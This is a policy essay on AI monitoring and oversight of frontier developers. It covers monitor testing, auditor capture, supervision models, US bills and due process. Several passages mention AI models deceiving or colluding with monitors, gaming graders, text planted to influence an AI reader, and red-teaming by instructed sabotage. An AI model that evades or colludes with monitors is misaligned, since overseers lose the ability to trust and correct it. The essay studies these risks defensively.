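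These results don't show that a finished product would behave this way. o3 is an old model, safety training might have changed the outcome, and the trend varied between tasks. None of the models was working as a monitor. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor watching a model in use as a kind of grader, so the watched model might learn to satisfy the monitor rather than the rule it enforces.

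The way a monitor is trained could bias its reports. It might learn to raise few alerts if the monitored company scored its reports during training, or too many if a regulator rewarded it for every alert. Someone independent of the company should score it on cases with known answers, including plenty with no breach. The wording of a request to the monitor could matter too, since Queen and Zou found that models' tendency to praise whatever a user prefers has grown stronger. "Check whether these tests finished in time" is a safer instruction than "confirm that the company complied".

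The records may also contain text written to influence an AI reader. Queen and Zou found that newer models are less susceptible to such instructions than older ones, but not immune. In experiments, AI models have sometimes deceived their monitors or colluded with them. A monitor should therefore not be able to close a serious case or delete a record, so that a person or another monitor can go back to the original evidence.

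### Horizon and over-reliance on machines

People can give a computer's output too much weight even when they have the power to overrule it. The best-known British example is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon did not use AI. From 1999, the Post Office introduced it in branches run by subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed and had to replace any money missing from their accounts.

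Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. One subpostmaster, Jo Hamilton, called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watched it double as she followed the instructions. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought many of those cases.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little chance of finding that evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors. Many also recalled hearing that nobody else had reported problems. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions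 in 2024.

A frontier developer could defend itself against a false alert much better than a subpostmaster could, but an individual engineer whom the monitor flagged for switching off a safeguard might not. Anyone facing a penalty should be able to see the original records and the monitor's history of errors, and nobody should presume that the monitor is right. A regulator should also compare developers' complaints, because the monitor may be faulty if several of them dispute the same kind of alert.

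Over-reliance on the monitor can also favour a company, because staff who see "no breach" every night for a year may stop asking what the monitor checked.

### Comprehension audits

Over-reliance is harder to avoid if the people in charge no longer understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

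Bodkin and colleagues also examined public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though comment counts are a rough measure of attention and public projects may differ from a frontier developer's private work.

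Their proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles an oral exam. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and study it before telling the team. The team then has a short time to prepare for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Team members must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. Each important part must have at least one person who understands it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know.

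Suppose an AI agent wrote the software that blocks untested models. An auditor might ask what happens when someone files the test results under the model's old name. If nobody on the team can answer, the company must pause any release that depends on the software until someone can. A team that repeatedly fails to answer such questions would temporarily lose its authority to release anything.

A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a tenth of projects would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If a quarter would fail, nine are enough.

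No frontier developer has tried the idea, and the grading criteria are untested. Staff might study hard between the notice and the meeting, which is why the notice is short. A company could also scapegoat engineers after giving them too much AI-written work to understand, so Bodkin and colleagues would forbid disciplinary action over a failed audit. A team that fully understands its work can still break a rule on purpose.

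The same exam would suit the people who operate a monitor. If a regulator's staff need the monitor's help to explain why it dismissed an alert, their approval adds little.

### Testing the monitor

The most direct way to test a monitor is to plant breaches and see whether it catches them. If it catches 29 out of 29, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of breaches like those, though real ones may be harder to find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a more demanding version called oversight red-teaming, in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage research and the company checks whether its oversight detects this. Someone has to keep a sealed list of the planted breaches so that none is ever used as evidence against an employee.

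Regulators should publish a monitor's error rates, broken down by type of breach. Suppose a test uses 1,000 planted breaches, of which 800 are simple date errors and 200 are exceptions hidden in messages. A monitor that misses 2% of the date errors and 42% of the hidden exceptions has an overall miss rate of 10%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure alone that its main weakness is hidden exceptions. Each published rate also needs a date and a version number.

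Random human review would rarely find what a monitor misses. In the earlier example of a million log items a day, one of them a missed breach, a person who checked 1,000 random unflagged items each day would take nearly three years on average to find one. But the same person could recheck all 400 of a month's internal deployments in 100 hours, at 15 minutes each.

These results are of little use if the monitor changes after the test. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name while the service appears to work normally. They built a system that ties test evidence to the exact model and settings that produced it. When they switched a code-auditing tool from one OpenAI model to another, the system withdrew its earlier verdict and marked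 the tool "inconclusive" until it had compatible evidence. They did not measure how accurately the tool found bugs. A regulator using this approach would need to decide in advance whether to block a deployment when the monitor is marked inconclusive or allow it with a recorded exception.

Open-weight models make it easier to keep the monitor on a fixed version, because the regulator holds the weights. The regulator can also let outside researchers test them. But a fixed monitor falls further behind the frontier over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. The monitored company also has more time to learn a fixed monitor's weaknesses. Scheduled replacements would help, with the regulator running the old and new versions side by side on the same planted breaches before each switch.

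AI regulators would have to write much of this testing procedure themselves. American bank regulators have guidance on validating the models banks use, but Bodkin and colleagues note that its 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

### Human auditors fail too

Supporters of AI monitoring can reply that human auditors are unreliable too. Three legally trained people disagreed completely about the credit-scoring system in AIReg-Bench, and some of the firms hired to monitor Chinese air pollution seem to have been lenient with cities that gave them other work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that outside auditors may hesitate to criticise an AI developer that pays them or controls their access.

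An AI monitor is also easier to test than a human auditor. A regulator can run the same version on 1,000 planted breaches overnight and repeat the test after every update, which would be impossible with a person.

This reply is fairly strong against anyone who would reject AI monitors for being imperfect. It is a weaker argument for replacing people with them, because different human auditors make different mistakes. If the same AI monitors six developers, it can make the same mistake at all six every night, and anyone who corrupts one update can affect them all.

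A mediocre human auditor may therefore add more than a better AI monitor. If the first monitor misses 100 of 1,000 breaches, a second AI monitor that shares half its blind spots would leave 50 of those 100 undetected. A person who misses 40% of breaches, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, would leave only 40.

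## Who runs the monitoring and with what powers

An AI monitor that compares deployment logs with test records will raise the same alert whoever runs it, but the operator decides who hears about the alert and whether anyone has to act on it. The operator could be the developer, a private auditor, an industry body or a government supervisor. Any of them could come to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public, a problem known as capture.

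| Operator | Who pays | What it may see | What it may order | Main route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own audit team | The developer | Potentially everything | Whatever the board lets it order | Staff depend on the company for pay and promotion |
| A private auditor or independent verification organisation | Usually the developer | What its contract or the law allows | Usually nothing, though it can withhold a certificate or alert a regulator | It wants the company to hire it again |
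| An industry body | Its members, through fees | What its rules make members hand over | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Its members supply its budget and much of its expertise |
| A government supervisor | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | What the law allows, including records nobody scheduled for review | Corrections, delays, halts and fines, if the law provides for them | Staff may hope to work for the company or come to share its outlook |

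### Auditors and industry bodies

The developer's own monitoring team would find problems soonest and could fix many of them within hours, but it is also the easiest to overrule. Having the team report to the board instead of to managers helps, but the board also wants the product to sell.

Private auditors are more independent, but funding is a problem. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). But OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR used to investigate OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). This suggests that a nonprofit may struggle to do AI-assisted audits without help from the company it is auditing, although accepting that help doesn't make its findings wrong.

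Personal ties are also hard to avoid. One of the lead investigators is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. Curi reports that the companies replied that the field has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

Fathom, which promotes independent verification, supports a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Competition could improve methods and lower prices, but the company under review would be the customer and might prefer a lenient verifier. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

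An industry body could avoid some of this by collecting fees from every developer and choosing the inspectors itself. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. Such a body could pay staff more than a government office and change its technical rules faster.

FINRA's powers depend on the law, however. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, while a body for frontier developers might have six, each supplying roughly a sixth of its income, which would make it hard to discipline a member that might leave. An AI equivalent would also need a public regulator above it, as FINRA has in the SEC.

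### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own state-certified auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013.

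A two-year experiment with 473 factories randomly put about half of them under new auditing rules. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smokestack emissions. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on honest readings.

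The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the central fund or the repeat measurements. AI audits are also harder to repeat than smokestack measurements, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safety test was adequate.

Still, the result casts doubt on the common safeguard of banning payment that depends on the auditor's findings. Even without a bonus for clean reports, an auditor in Gujarat had a reason to file them, because it could lose next year's contract by reporting honestly. Anthropic's draft federal bill has this weakness, since it would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

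Developers could instead pay into a common fund. A regulator would assign auditors from an approved list and have someone else repeat part of each audit. Auditors would also have to turn down other work from the companies they might check, because Chinese cities used side contracts to influence monitors they didn't pay directly. There are only a few qualified AI auditors, so this rule might leave the regulator with nobody to assign.

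### The case for a government supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise frontier developers much as they supervise banks. He defines supervision by officials' power to gather private information without first opening an investigation and their power to use their own judgment about how to respond.

The law would ban some activity, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. The developer would send regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more, sit in on internal meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

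Wills thinks this suits AI because many of the worst risks are uncertain. A government could learn about them early without writing rigid rules that soon go out of date. It could also find out about unannounced capabilities and how a company uses its own models.

Wills acknowledges that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Officials may also defer to companies that pay far higher salaries, or let their mandate spread to unrelated issues. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where it could work, no other approach would, and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

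#### A permanent team for each company

A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, assigns a permanent team to each developer. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams can learn how one company works, who makes its decisions and which of its reports need closer checking.

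The monitoring team may not need an office at the developer. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, whereas the American OCC has tended to station examiners in large banks. AI supervisors might need to be on site mainly to examine model weights, because copying them would be dangerous.

Supporters of this approach argue that standardised data feeds miss much of what a supervisor can learn by asking questions. Software needs data in a predictable form, so a company can arrange its affairs to look good in that data, but it is harder to prepare for an unexpected question.

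Suppose the monitoring feed shows that a manager approved an exception for a newly deployed model and gave the reason as "low risk". The record is complete, so the automated monitor raises no alert. A human supervisor could ask who judged the risk to be low, and might learn that the safety lead was on holiday and nobody else had read the partial test results. The log would not have shown that problem. But a supervisor could not read a million log entries a day, so automated monitoring and human questioning work best together.

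Assigning 15 to 20 supervisors to each of six frontier developers would take 90 to 120 people. If each supervisor cost $400,000 a year, including expenses, supervision would cost at most $8 million a year per developer. That is 0.08% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and a levy could cover it. Recruiting 120 people with the right skills may be harder than funding their work.

Supervisors who spend their days with the people they oversee are more prone to regulatory capture. Bank and nuclear regulators can partly counter this by moving staff to a different company every few years, making them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examining one issue at several companies at once. Comparing companies also helps reveal the risks they create for each other, which supervisors who had studied banks one at a time missed in 2008.

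Supervisors may also see a problem and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. More data would not have helped much. Besides the power to make findings, a supervisor needs deadlines for acting on them.

### The White House accord

The federal government currently relies on companies and the auditors they choose. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

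- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all the others and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

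On December 3, the companies agreed to dates for these commitments. By December 31, each will hire an auditor, form its internal team, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Stan writes that by January 31, 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for the controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check exist, and the company will write those standards itself.

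The accord also leaves "independent" undefined, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the biggest risks from the audit. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality reviews. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but she is right about the gap. Accreditation alone would not close it, since Gujarat's auditors also had state certification.

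In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) asks Congress to go further, with mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would replace this voluntary system. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ mainly in who would test the models and how much developers would need permission to do.

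| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who evaluates | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must satisfy | Government safety standards | A licensing process, with approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
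| How the government can block a model | The Commerce Secretary can stop its release | The regulator can refuse approval | The government can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most for continuous monitoring. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so they would have a reason to be in the company when staff began using an untested model. The MONITOR Act ties approval to release, which wouldn't by itself cover a model that only employees use.

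The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A monitor could check such a limit only if the government defined it by something measurable, such as the computing power or the number of AI agents assigned to research.

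Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halts would begin almost immediately. At the current pace, a developer could release about five major models in those 18 months. The sponsors also plan civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

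In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas he had heard. The MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), gives the evaluation work to private organisations, so its rules on who may choose and pay them will matter a great deal.

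The first version of the FRONTIER Act, announced in July in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), would have required each "very large" developer to hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment of its safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, puts the threshold for that group at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation per day.

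The July version would also have overridden some state laws on auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. OpenAI has backed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. However, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Congress has passed none of the bills.

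### From an alert to a penalty

A monitor's alert should start an inquiry and never replace one. Between 2013 and 2015, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions, it found that 93% were wrong. Many people had already paid penalties or lost wages and tax refunds.

The steps could work as follows for a frontier developer. The time limits are illustrative, and the alert concerns the model that went live on Tuesday, before its tests finished on Thursday.

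1. **Query.** The monitor asks the company for the missing test record, and the company has two working days to answer. If someone filed the results under an old name, the case ends here.
2. **Human finding.** An inspector reads the original records, interviews the people involved and writes down which duty the company seems to have broken and why.
3. **Right of reply.** The company sees the evidence and the monitor's record of errors, and has ten days to dispute the finding.
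4. **Order.** An official who didn't conduct the inquiry decides what must change. The order might suspend staff access until the tests are complete, or require a correction to the next risk summary. The company can appeal to a court.
5. **Penalty.** If the breach was serious, repeated or deliberate, the state asks a court for a fine.

A company's own auditors or a private verifier could run the queries and make the findings. Only a public authority, or an industry body with legal backing, could compel the company to obey an order or pay a fine. A private verifier should therefore be required to report serious findings to a body with those powers. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report certain kinds of imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

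A daily fine would add pressure on the company not to delay during the later steps. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting two weeks could have cost a company up to $14 million.

#### When software could halt a model

These steps take weeks, which is too slow when a model is attacking other computers. In that case, an official could order a pause before hearing the company's reply. The pause should expire within a few days unless a more senior official or a judge renews it.

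Software could impose some pauses without human approval. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day before 3:25 p.m. The trigger is exact and public, and the pause is short. A rule that no model may go live without a finished test record is similarly exact, and blocking a model that nobody is using yet does little harm. In the earlier example of 400 internal deployments a month, the monitor's false alerts would block one model about every two and a half months.

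Shutting down a model that millions of people already use is a much bigger step. If every alert from the log with a million daily entries triggered a halt, the monitor would cause about 1,000 wrongful halts a day. Attackers could also plant false evidence to take a rival's service offline. A person should decide whether to shut a model down, though the company has to be able to do it quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

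Deciding what should justify such an order is harder. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that officials need to know in advance what evidence is enough, who can act and whether the shutdown procedure works. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives officials little help in deciding when to act.

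Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This standard would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a skipped safety test would rarely meet it, because without the test nobody knows how dangerous the model is. A lower standard for briefly delaying a new deployment would deal with this problem.

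### Limits on searches and state surveillance

American law also limits what a government monitor could demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show the police their guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but it counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards.

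A nightly data feed fits this rule awkwardly, since the company gets no separate demand to challenge. A law could let developers contest each new category of data before it is added. Making supervision a condition of training very large models, as Wills suggests, might also make the inspections easier to defend in court, but courts haven't ruled on this.

Compelled statements raise free speech questions. In a 2024 case brought by the social media company X, a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment where it required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report a fact, such as the date a test finished, should be easier to defend than a requirement to give the company's opinion on a disputed risk.

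A government could also misuse a monitor it was legally entitled to run. Customers' conversations with a chatbot could reveal who is planning a protest or asking about immigration law. Officials could threaten to halt a model because it criticised a politician. Secrecy would make either abuse harder to discover. Advocacy groups objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the federal framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential, and asked the president to publish it.

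The simplest protection is to keep customers' conversations out of the government's feed. A law could also forbid the supervisor from sharing data with the police without a warrant. The supervisor's searches should go into a tamper-evident log that a court or legislative auditor can inspect, so that officials face the same kind of check as the companies.

### Staff who talk to outside evaluators

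Outside evaluators often depend on employees to explain the records, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how risky that can be for the employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that one of the three believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing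 safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control some of what its staff tell outsiders, because outsiders could leak security flaws or customers' data. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will probably say less to an evaluator, who would then learn mostly what the company had approved.

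Existing whistleblower law may not protect staff who talk to an outside monitor. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. Staff would have more protection when speaking to a government supervisor with a legal right to interview them than to a contractor the developer has invited in.

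A private evaluator and the company could agree in writing, before the work begins, which company staff may speak freely to the evaluator, which secure channels they should use, and which few subjects need approval, such as unpatched security flaws. The company would have to tell the evaluator whenever it disciplined one of those employees, and an independent person could review the case before any dismissal took effect.
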